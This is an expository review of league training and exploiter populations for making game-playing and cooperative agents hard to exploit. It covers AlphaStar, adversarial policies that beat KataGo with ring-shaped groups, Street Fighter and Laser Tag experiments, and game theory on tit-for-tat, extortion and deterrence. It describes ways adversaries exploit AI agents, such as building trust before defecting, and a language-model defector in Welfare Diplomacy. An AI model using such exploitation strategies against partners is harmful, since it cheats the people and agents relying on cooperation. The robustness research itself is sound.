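# Exploiter populations and league training as a defence for cooperative agents

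## Cooperative agents, exploiters and what has to be measured

League training trains game-playing agents against a growing pool of opponents, the league, which holds current agents and frozen copies of past ones. Some members of the league are exploiters, which exist only to find and use the weaknesses of the main agent, the one the developers want to make robust. The method comes from competitive games. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) cites the league behind AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It is much less clear whether league training would also help agents that are supposed to cooperate. An agent that trades or shares a road with strangers can lose a great deal if a partner takes advantage of it, or if it treats every stranger as a cheat.

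### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives information about the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) defines as a signal of the action's immediate benefit. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) defines a policy as a map from states to probabilities over actions, so a policy can be "cooperate nine times in ten". Training shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more reward over time. A frozen agent can still react to events within a game, but training no longer changes its policy.

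In a game with other agents, an agent's reward also depends on their choices, so its training partners shape what it learns. The easiest partners to obtain are copies of the agent itself, a setup that the *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls self-play.

A best response is a policy that gets the highest payoff against a given fixed policy. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best response to a player who always picks rock, but it loses every round to a player who always picks scissors. Two policies that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

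### Three kinds of game

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a shared-reward game such as the card game Hanabi, all players receive the same reward. Mixed-motive games fall between these extremes, and *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) describes their rewards as neither fully aligned nor strictly opposed. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give alliance politics as an example. Allies gain by working together, but each may gain more by letting the others bear the burden.

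Two-player zero-sum games are unusually well suited to building robust agents. Dafoe and colleagues note that the policy with the best worst case in these games is also a Nash equilibrium policy. An agent can prepare for the most dangerous opponent without giving up joint gains, because there are none. In mixed-motive games, however, caution can deprive both players of gains. Research has nevertheless leaned towards conflict. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that around 10–15% of multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics papers.

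### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard simple model of a mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in two well-known computer tournaments around 1980.

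A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other also scores less than mutual cooperation, because 5 and 0 average 2.5.

In a single round, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Repetition changes this, as Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, explain: when the game goes on indefinitely, cooperative equilibria exist as well, because players can answer each other's past moves. Three strategies are enough to see how. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the partner. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move. It is the simplest form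 of conditional cooperation, which means cooperating as long as the partner does and withdrawing cooperation when it does not. Over 100 rounds the strategy on the left earns these totals:

| | against always cooperate | against always defect | against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Always defect | 500 | 100 | 104 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | 99 | 300 |

The best response to always cooperate is always defect, which scores 500 points over 100 rounds while the cooperator scores 0. Always defect is also the best response to itself. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 104, whereas steady cooperation would have earned 300. Tit-for-tat is still slightly exploitable, because a partner who knows that round 100 is the last can cooperate for 99 rounds, defect once without retaliation,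 and finish with 302. Axelrod's second tournament prevented this by not telling players how long the matches would be.

Tit-for-tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, the first against a field of 14 entries and the second against 63. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the surviving code and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat came first in about 63% of the runs, but they also found that the original field had been especially favourable to it. A policy that scores well in a league may likewise owe its score to the other policies in that league.

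### Why cooperative training leaves an agent exposed

If an agent trains only with partners that always cooperate, and its reward is the pair's joint total, it gains nothing by cheating them. Always cooperate and tit-for-tat then produce the same moves and rewards. Training does not favour tit-for-tat, because the agent never has occasion to retaliate. The agent may finish with either policy, and the difference appears only when it meets a defector. It then scores 0 points if it always cooperates and 99 if it plays tit-for-tat.

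Lerer and Peysakhovich trained cooperative agents that were open to exploitation in a game called Coins. Two players move around a small grid and earn 1 point for each coin they pick up, but when a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Agents trained in self-play on their own scores learned to take every coin, while those trained on the sum of both scores learned to leave the other's coins alone and averaged 68 points each when playing together. Against a selfish agent, a cooperative agent scored 58 points less than a second selfish agent would have in its place.

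Language models show the same weakness. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models exchanged messages and then divided coins that were worth more to one of them than to the other. Models trained on summed rewards earned 49.9 points per round with each other. When paired with models trained only on their own rewards, they earned 17.5 and their partners earned 50.6. Two of these selfish models earned 27.5 each when paired, so a cooperator facing a selfish partner would have done better by being selfish too.

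A model can also end up in this position without special training. In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), an experiment with language models in a variant of the board game Diplomacy, a single defector could exploit the other players. The others kept disarming next to openly aggressive neighbours, and still attributed peaceful motives to them long after the attacks had begun.

### The proposal and the worry

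League training suggests adding exploiters to the training population as a remedy. Developers freeze the main agent and train an exploiter against the frozen copy. They add that exploiter to the pool, resume training the main agent against the whole pool, and then repeat the process. Each new exploiter is trained to find weaknesses that remain after the earlier rounds, while the old ones stay in the pool so that the main agent does not forget how to handle them. In the prisoner's dilemma, meeting defectors breaks the tie between always cooperate and tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat scores higher by retaliating.

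In zero-sum games, adversaries have exposed flaws that the agent under attack then learned to fix, as *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) recounts. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) argues that adversarial training could reveal both a cooperative agent's limitations and the kinds of partner it has rarely met. The same paper warns that an adversary may sabotage the joint task and so no longer resemble any partner the agent will have to deal with. A main agent can learn little from a partner with whom no policy could do well.

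Even if the exploiters behave like plausible cheats, the main agent may learn to play defensively, withholding cooperation from partners who would have returned it. The table shows that against a partner that always defects, always defect earns 100 points and tit-for-tat earns 99, so in a pool of only such partners the reward favours defecting from the start. Benign partners, which cooperate when treated cooperatively, shift the reward towards cooperation, and the policy that scores higher depends on the mix of the two kinds of partner.

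The main agent also has to tell exploiters from benign partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent with no memory of its partner's behaviour cannot maintain cooperation in games like Coins, because the current state of the board doesn't show who took what. Such an agent can only treat every partner alike. Even to an agent with a memory, an exploiter that cooperates for fifty rounds before its first defection looks exactly like a benign partner until then. An agent that has met many of these exploiters might come to distrust good behaviour.

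Some evidence suggests that hardening an agent against adversaries can make it perform worse in ordinary conditions. Czempin and Gleave describe an earlier zero-sum experiment by Gleave and colleagues, in which an agent given extra training against an adversary did worse against its ordinary opponent. They also describe work on automated driving by Kuutti and colleagues. Driving is only partly competitive, so a policy that is optimal against hostile vehicles might do poorly among normal ones, and Kuutti's team added a penalty to keep the hardened driver close to its original behaviour. These cases make the worry reasonable, but neither involves a repeated dilemma, so whether hardening would reduce cooperation remains open.

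The goal in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is agents that resist exploitation without escalating conflict or permanently ending cooperation after one bad experience.

### Two measurements

Judging whether a league has produced such an agent requires measuring both how much the agent loses to a freshly trained exploiter and how well it does with benign partners.

Exploitability can be measured by freezing the main agent, training a new exploiter against it and recording how much the agent loses. The exploiter has to be new because resistance to familiar attackers is weak evidence of resistance to the next one. In the experiment by Gleave and colleagues, an agent trained against an adversary withstood that adversary but lost to a new one trained by the same procedure.

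Testing an agent against a plain defector takes less effort than training an exploiter, and Lerer and Peysakhovich begin with that test. Their Safety score, the source of the −58 figure in Coins, is the agent's result against a defector minus the result a defector would have had in its place. They then add a stronger test, in which a learner trains against the frozen agent and looks for any way to exploit it. This can reveal serious weaknesses that a plain defector would miss. Weis and colleagues trained an agent that works out its partner's strategy during a match and moves to the best response. A plain defector would have gained little against it, because the best response to a defector is to defect. But a new agent that trained only against a frozen copy learned to steer the copy's adaptation towards lopsided cooperation and kept the larger share of the reward.

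The result also depends on whose points the tester counts. In a zero-sum game, the exploiter's gain equals the main agent's loss. In the coin-dividing game of Piche and colleagues, the two differ widely. The selfish models earned 0.7 points more per round from a cooperator than another cooperator would have, while the exploited cooperator lost more than 32. A study that reported only the exploiter's gain would make those cooperators look almost safe. Any such figure is also a lower limit, since an exploiter that fails may have trained too briefly or searched in the wrong place.

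The simplest way to measure how an agent does with benign partners is to pair it with a copy of itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this SelfMatch and treat it as a rough indicator of how the agent would do with other conditional cooperators. It is an easy test, because copies share the same habits and will read each other's signals correctly. Cross-play, which pairs agents that did not train together, is harder and closer to meeting a stranger. The agent's own score can also mislead here. Always defect earns 500 points against always cooperate, the highest score in the table, but its willing partner earns nothing. The pair's joint total is therefore 500 points, whereas two cooperators would have made 600.

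Always defect also shows why exploitability cannot be the only measure. It earns at least 1 point per round and concedes at most 1, so no exploiter can profit from it. But it scores only 100 points against a copy of itself, compared with 300 for tit-for-tat. In Coins, the corresponding policy has a Safety score of 0, far better than the cooperators' −58, but it averages only 2 points with agents of its own type, while the cooperators average 68.

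Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a strategy that cooperates until its partner departs from the cooperative policy it expects, then defects permanently. In Coins, it treated harmless deviations as betrayal and scored the same as always defect, with 0 on Safety and 2 when paired with itself. In *Learning to Contest*, Savcı (2026) applied both kinds of test to teams that had trained to share a resource fairly without ever meeting a free-rider. One team gave everything to a lone free-rider. Another gave a free-rider no advantage, but wasted much of the resource even when no free-rider was present.

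## League training in competitive games

League training took its present form in AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind completed in 2019. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player sees only the map near their own units. AlphaStar received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which made the game zero-sum (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

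Plain self-play has problems in StarCraft because strategies beat each other in cycles. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, uses rock-paper-scissors as an example. An agent that favours rock plays against itself and learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and eventually back to rock. Each version beats the one before it but forgets how to beat older ones, so the agent makes no overall progress. Vinyals and colleagues measured this forgetting by comparing an agent trained only by self-play with one that also practised against frozen past copies. The self-play agent's rating was almost as high, but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

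An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against all its past versions with equal probability. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture of those versions converges to a Nash equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the mixture. DeepMind found this method too weak for StarCraft and borrowed an idea from human players, who often practise with friends. A good practice partner only has to expose the friend's flaws, not beat every opponent, and exploiters fill this role in the league.

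### Three roles

AlphaStar's neural network first learned to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 971,000 recorded games, and the resulting agent was already better than 84% of ranked players. Twelve agents then started from this one and trained by reinforcement learning: three main agents (one for each playable race), three main exploiters and six league exploiters. From time to time the system froze a copy of each agent and added it to the league. After 44 days the league had almost 900 members.

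The three roles differ in whom they play, when their copies join the league and what happens to them afterwards:

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all frozen members, 15% past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat | Current main agents, or their older copies while it is still losing badly | All frozen members |
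| When a copy joins | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every member in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Afterwards | Keeps learning | Restarts from the imitation agent | Restarts with 25% probability |

Suppose a main exploiter discovers an early attack that the main agents cannot stop. Once it wins more than 70% of its games, a frozen copy joins the league and the exploiter starts again from the imitation agent so that it can find a different attack. The main agents keep losing to the frozen copy, so the matchmaking system gives them more games against it until they learn a defence. If they later forget the defence, their win rate against the copy falls and the system matches them with it more often again.

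A league exploiter looks for strategies that no member of the league can beat. Such a strategy may be easy to counter, but this does no harm because only the main agents have to play outside the league. Nine of the twelve learning agents were exploiters, and each agent used the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of the training computation went to exploiters.

### Choosing opponents

With hundreds of frozen members, most matches would teach a main agent nothing, because it already wins them. AlphaStar therefore uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to how often the learner beats them. If w(B) is the learner's win rate against a frozen opponent B, the probability of playing B next is

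P(B) = f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C)),

where the sum runs over all candidates C and f is a weighting function. The default is f(w) = (1 − w)ᵖ. It gives no matches to opponents that the learner always beats, and a larger p concentrates more of the matches on the hardest ones. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source version of the three roles, squares the term, so that p = 2. AlphaStar's main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength.

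A main agent might face three frozen opponents: an old copy it beats 90% of the time, a recent copy it beats half the time, and an exploiter it beats only 20% of the time.

| Opponent | Win rate w | (1 − w)² | Share of matches | w(1 − w) | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old copy | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| Recent copy | 0.5 | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| Exploiter | 0.2 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

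Equal probabilities may be tolerable with three opponents, since each would get a third of the matches. In a league of 900, however, a single successful exploiter would get one match in 900, and a learner could ignore it while barely lowering its average result. Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one.

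If a cooperative agent's score replaced its win rate in the formula, the agent would train mostly with the partners that give it its lowest scores, including persistent defectors, and would play few games with benign partners. Developers would have to reserve a share of matches for benign partners, much as AlphaStar reserves 35% for self-play.

### The general scheme: adding best responses to a pool

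League training belongs to a family of methods that build a pool of policies one best response at a time. The general form is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It repeats three steps. First, the developers play every policy in the pool against every other and record the results in a payoff table. They then treat the table as a small game in which each move is a choice of policy from the pool, and solve it for a Nash equilibrium, which gives each policy a probability. Finally, they train a new policy as a best response to opponents drawn with those probabilities and add it to the pool.

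In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a pool containing only rock is paper. Paper beats rock, so once it joins the pool, the equilibrium of the game restricted to those two policies puts all the probability on paper, and the next best response is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third. No policy can gain anything against that mixture, so the process stops, and the mixture is the solution of the full game. Self-play would cycle endlessly through the same three policies because it keeps only the latest one.

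Ding (2026), in the Princeton doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, presents fictitious self-play, PSRO and league training as one algorithm with different rules for drawing opponents. Fictitious self-play draws all past policies equally often, PSRO draws them according to their equilibrium probabilities, and league training gives each role its own rule.

The theory assumes that the learner finds a best response each time. Czempin and Gleave point out that reinforcement learning may never find one, because it can settle on a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would do better. A pool can therefore stop producing successful exploiters while the main agent still has serious weaknesses.

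### What the exploiters added in StarCraft

Vinyals and colleagues tested the roles by training smaller leagues on one map with one race. Main agents alone reached an Elo rating, which is calculated from wins and losses, of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. To measure exploitability, the team compared whole leagues by letting each choose its best mixture of members against the other. Scores rose from 6% for main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

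Neither figure comes from training a new exploiter against a finished agent. The opponents used for the Elo ratings included early main agents and league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, so some of them resembled the opponents that a league already produces. In matches against people, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but it played under anonymous accounts, and the paper notes that matches under these conditions do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

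During training, the main exploiters did worse and worse against the main agents. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. The main agents also improved against test opponents that had learned specific human strategies, which gave this reading some independent support. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt AlphaStar's league in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to find weaknesses, which offers another explanation for the decline. Searching the whole space of strategies from scratch may have become too hard once the main agent was strong. They also pointed to AlphaStar's published games against people, in which top players easily beat it with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack with defensive turrets.

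Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) had earlier tried to copy AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X*, using 288 graphics processors where AlphaStar had used 3,072 specialised processor cores. Their league showed little variety in strategy after five days of training. They restored some variety by tuning six versions of the imitation agent, each on human games with particular units or strategies, and starting exploiters from these versions.

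Huang and colleagues went further and gave each exploiter a target strategy taken from human games, described mainly by the order in which a player constructs the first 20 buildings and units. Some exploiters started from the latest main agent and refined the strategies that agent won with most often, looking for mistakes in detailed control. Others started from the imitation agent and practised strategies that the main agent carried out badly, with a reward for each correct step up to the first mistake. Each exploiter kept its target until its next restart.

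After ten days of training, the new main agent won at least 44% of its games against every member of both leagues. The main agent from the rebuilt AlphaStar league won only 1% against the opponent it did worst against, though its average win rate was 70%. The exploiters don't account for all of this difference, because the new agent had also learned to predict its opponent's strategy and to scout. In separate tests, though, exploiters with random targets made the main agent more robust, and exploiters with chosen targets helped more.

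Huang and colleagues then asked three professionals to play 20 games each against the finished agent and encouraged them to look for weaknesses. The agent led all three at first, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It finished level with two of them and beat the third 12–8. This tests exploitability much better than anonymous matches do, although 20 games give a person little practice compared with the millions of steps a trained exploiter gets.

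For cooperative agents, the natural counterpart would be to assign exploiters particular ways of cheating, such as building trust for a long time before defecting. An exploiter that searches freely may never find these strategies.

### Population size and its price

Czempin and Gleave tested directly whether a larger population makes an agent harder to exploit. They trained a main agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting values. They alternated between training the opponents against a frozen main agent and training the main agent against the frozen opponents, so all the opponents acted as main exploiters. Afterwards they froze the main agent, trained a new adversary against it and counted the training steps until the adversary outperformed the main agent.

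In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. A new adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to outperform an agent that had trained for 25 million steps in ordinary self-play. Training the agent against a population of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents generally increased the number of steps the adversary needed, though the results were noisy and the gains shrank as the population grew. Against an agent trained with 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps as against the self-play agent, but it still won on average given enough training.

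The results were different in Simple Push, where one player tries to keep the other away from a landmark and only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target. Attacks worked only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals. Training against two opponents then made the main agent much more robust, and training against 4, 8 or 16 did no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and Simple Push allows only a handful.

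Training with n opponents takes n + 1 times as many steps as training the main agent alone, because each opponent trains for as long as the main agent does. With 80 opponents in Laser Tag, the total is about 2 billion steps. This raised the number of training steps an attacker needed from under 15 million to under 30 million. Czempin and Gleave consider the extra training acceptable where the defender has far more computing power than likely attackers, or can limit how often an attacker may play against the agent.

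### New exploiters still win

Later measurements have been less favourable to the method. Ding reports tests in the fighting game Street Fighter II, with both sides playing the same character. For each training method, the experimenters froze the best agent and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Separate agents played the left and right sides of the screen.

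| Training method | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) | Best Elo rating (left / right) |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 94% / 94% | 1,682 / 1,503 |
| PSRO | 97% / 88% | 1,262 / 1,517 |
| Fictitious self-play | 100% / 95% | 1,079 / 1,150 |
| Two agents learning only from each other | 96% / 91% | 1,082 / 1,164 |

Exploiters won 99% of the time against an agent that had trained only against the game's built-in opponents, and Ding concludes that training against other learners helped somewhat. The league's agents were rated much higher than two agents that trained against each other's latest versions, but they were about as exploitable, even though the league trained for about 14 times as many steps. People could also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by defending and adding well-timed low kicks.

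These results conflict less with those from Laser Tag than they appear to. An exploiter that trains until it stops improving will reach a high win rate against any agent with a serious flaw, however long that takes. Czempin and Gleave measured the training time an exploiter needed, which was longer against agents trained with larger populations. Together, the two experiments suggest that population training can delay an exploiter that keeps training but seldom stops it. The Street Fighter runs were also small by AlphaStar's standards, using one server and eight graphics processors.

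### Repeated hardening in Go

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary won by letting KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones, whose danger KataGo did not detect until too late. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

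KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of the program's self-play games from positions in which this attack was under way. The updated program defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested it against new adversaries and also built their own defence, which comes closer to a league. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's games were against the frozen adversary and the rest were self-play.

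| Defended version of KataGo | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| Official version, May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| Official version, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Official version, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of hardening | 81% | 512 |
| After nine rounds of hardening | 42% | 65,536 |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the figures don't form a trend. Still, every defended version lost often to an attacker it had not played before, even though KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions. The attacker that won 81% of its games had used less than 5% of the computation that went into the defended program and had never encountered the versions from earlier rounds.

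With a moderate amount of search, the hardened program beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds, including those it had last trained against many rounds before. It had retained its defences against old attacks but failed to generalise to new ones. Most of the successful attacks still used a ring-shaped group, with changes in its size, position or contents that make little difference to a human defender. Tseng and colleagues also tried a different type of neural network, in case the original design was at fault, and found it vulnerable to the same kind of attack. They now suspect self-play itself, because an opponent with the same strength and tendencies gives the program little incentive to explore.

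Hardening gave partial protection. When the program searched more, the nine-round version was harder to attack than the original. *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's own summary, adds that finding new attacks took more computation than it had against undefended KataGo. The nine rounds were also narrower than a league. Each adversary started from the previous one, without the restarts and separate roles that AlphaStar used to keep its exploiters varied, and Tseng and colleagues name diversity in training as one of two main gaps. A full league might do better in Go. The newest program in their tests dates from May 2024, and *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cited the attacks on KataGo as an example of the flaws in superhuman Go programs.

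### Signs of a cost to ordinary play

In the experiment by Gleave and colleagues, where hardening made an agent worse against its normal opponent, the victims were simulated robots trained by self-play on tasks such as getting past an opponent. Czempin and Gleave recount that an adversary with only 3% as much training learned to beat them by falling over and curling into a ball. This tactic would be hopeless against most opponents, but it confused the victims.

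Training against a single fully trained adversary gives an agent a very narrow range of opponents. Adding exploiters made AlphaStar's main agents stronger overall, which suggests that a broader range can avoid the loss of general skill. Tseng and colleagues kept 82% of KataGo's games as self-play to preserve its skill, while accepting that average strength might suffer. They also note that Go involves no fundamental trade-off between playing well in general and resisting attacks, because a perfect player would do both. Any loss of skill in these games comes from the limits of the network or its training.

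Kuutti and colleagues first trained a driving agent by imitation, then hardened it by training it against a group of adversarial cars that kept learning alongside it. The cars earned rewards by causing collisions, and the researchers also tested attacks limited to collisions the driver could have prevented. During hardening, the driver received a penalty for departing from its original policy. Without that penalty, it might brake or swerve too readily in normal traffic.

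AlphaStar used a similar penalty for a different reason. Its agents lost reward when their choices drifted too far from those of the imitation agent, which kept them practising strategies that people use. In a test without exploiters, the penalty raised the agent's rating from 1,020 to 1,400. A similar penalty could keep a cooperative agent near a cooperative starting policy while it trains against exploiters. It would have to allow retaliation, though, because an agent held too close to a policy of always cooperating could not learn to defend itself.

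### Where hurting the opponent and helping oneself coincide

StarCraft, Go, Street Fighter and Laser Tag are all zero-sum. An exploiter that trains only to win therefore does its opponent as much harm as it can, and a main agent that learns to prevent that harm also learns to win. This lets developers give every member of the league the same simple objective. Czempin and Gleave chose zero-sum games partly for this reason. They also expected agents trained in games with joint gains to be easier to exploit, because such agents may have learned to cooperate in ways that leave them open to abuse.

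When both players can gain by cooperating, an exploiter that maximises its own score may behave very differently from one that minimises its partner's. Suppose an exploiter plays 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat and knows when the game will end. If it is rewarded for its own score, it defects only in the last round and finishes with 302 points to its partner's 297. If it is rewarded for lowering its partner's score, it defects in every round and finishes with 104 points to its partner's 99. In a game where both players receive the same reward, the second objective leads to self-sabotage, since the exploiter can only lower its partner's score by lowering its own.

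## What game theory says about being cooperative and hard to exploit

When players can gain by cooperating, "unexploitable" can mean at least three things. A strategy can have one of these properties without the others, so a league that trains for the wrong one may produce an agent that can't be cheated but is also impossible to work with.

### Three meanings of "unexploitable"

An agent is *unbeatable* if it never earns less than its opponent, whatever the opponent does. Ueda (2023), in *Unexploitable games and unbeatable strategies*, studies this property in endlessly repeated games that treat all players alike. Being unbeatable depends only on the difference between the scores, so both scores can be low. Always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma is unbeatable, but two players who do it get 1 point each per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

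An agent is *safe* if it always earns at least its security value, which is the most it can guarantee itself against any opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the security value is 1 point per round, and always defecting guarantees it.

An agent *deters* exploitation if no opponent can do better than to cooperate with it. Deterrence works only on opponents that try to raise their own score, and an opponent that defects regardless can still lower the agent's score. When testers attack a frozen agent with an exploiter, the agent's loss measures safety and the exploiter's gain measures deterrence.

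*Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) uses the game of Chicken to show that a safe agent can still invite exploitation. Each player either yields or insists. If both yield, they get 0.5 each, and if both insist, they get nothing. If only one insists, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0.25. An agent that always yields is safe because it always gets at least its security value of 0.25, the most that any strategy can guarantee. But an opponent that knows the agent always yields will insist every time and get 1 per round, whereas taking turns would give each player 0.625 per round on average.

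The next table applies the three tests to strategies for an endless prisoner's dilemma in which nobody makes mistakes. The last column gives the average score per round when a strategy plays against a copy of itself.

| Strategy | Unbeatable | Safe | Deters exploitation | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | No | No | No | 3 |
| Always defect | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
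| Generous tit-for-tat | No | No | Yes | 3 |
| Extortion | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Tit-for-tat passes the first two tests only because the game never ends. It can fall 5 points behind its opponent and 1 point short of its security value, but these amounts are fixed, so their effect on the average payoff per round shrinks to zero as the game continues.

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections. In this example, it forgives one in four. Against a constant defector it earns 0.75 points per round, less than its security value, while the defector earns 2. The defector would have earned 3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, generous tit-for-tat deters exploitation as long as it forgives fewer than a third of defections.

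An extortionate strategy mixes cooperation and defection so that it always keeps the larger share of the gains. One version keeps its own gain over mutual defection at three times its partner's. A partner that always cooperates then earns about 1.91 points per round, while the extortioner earns 3.73. Any other policy by the partner lowers both scores or leaves them unchanged. However, two extortioners end up defecting against each other forever. An agent can therefore pass all three tests and still be an exploiter, so testers also need to measure how its partners fare.

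Unbeatable rules also exist for larger groups. Ueda proves that imitate-if-better is unbeatable in a class of games that includes the public goods game, where players choose whether to pay into a pot that everyone shares. The rule copies the highest scorer's last action whenever another player scored more. But free-riders always score more than contributors, so a single free-rider makes the imitator stop contributing for good.

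### How repetition supports cooperation

According to the folk theorem, the general result behind conditional cooperation, players who care enough about the future can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than their security value. They do this by following the pattern as long as everyone else does and punishing anyone who departs from it.

How much the future must matter for cooperation to hold depends on how defection is punished. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with probability δ, and a player answers any defection by defecting forever. The opponent can expect 3/(1 − δ) points from permanent cooperation, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) from defecting now. Cooperation is at least as good if δ is at least 1/2, which means the game lasts at least two rounds on average. Tit-for-tat punishes less, because an opponent can defect once, cooperate during one round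 of retaliation, and then return to mutual cooperation. This yields 5 points and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, so tit-for-tat deters it only if δ is at least 2/3, or an average of at least three rounds.

The folk theorem shows that cooperative equilibria exist, but training may not reach one. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* (Fudenberg and Karreskog, 2022) points out that repetition adds equilibria without removing the original ones, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts. The paper also says that economists often assume people will play the most cooperative equilibrium, but that this assumption fits laboratory behaviour poorly.

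Some standard learning goals even favour defection. Many algorithms aim for low external regret, which is the gap between what a player earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same sequence of opposing moves. Two tit-for-tat players earn 300 points each over 100 rounds. Constant defection against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so each player's regret is 200. But a tit-for-tat opponent would have stopped cooperating after the first defection, so a constant defector would actually have earned 104. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, note that when both players keep external regret low in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, average play converges to mutual defection. They propose a different measure that takes the opponent's reactions into account, and tit-for-tat does well on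 it. A league also has to let opponents react, because an agent trained on recorded moves could never learn that its defections change how opponents play.

### Partners, rivals and friendly rivals

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) builds on Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak's distinction between partner and rival strategies. A partner strategy earns the full reward of mutual cooperation when it meets a copy of itself. If an opponent's defections push the partner's average payoff below that reward, the opponent's average falls below it too. This deters exploitation, though the partner may still earn less than the opponent. A rival strategy never averages a lower payoff than its opponent.

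Being cooperative and being hard to exploit conflict from the first move of any game that might end soon. A partner must never defect first, or two copies playing each other would not get the full reward. But the game could end just after an opponent takes advantage, so a rival must never cooperate first, and two strict rivals never start cooperating. In an endless game without discounting, one lost round doesn't matter, and tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival.

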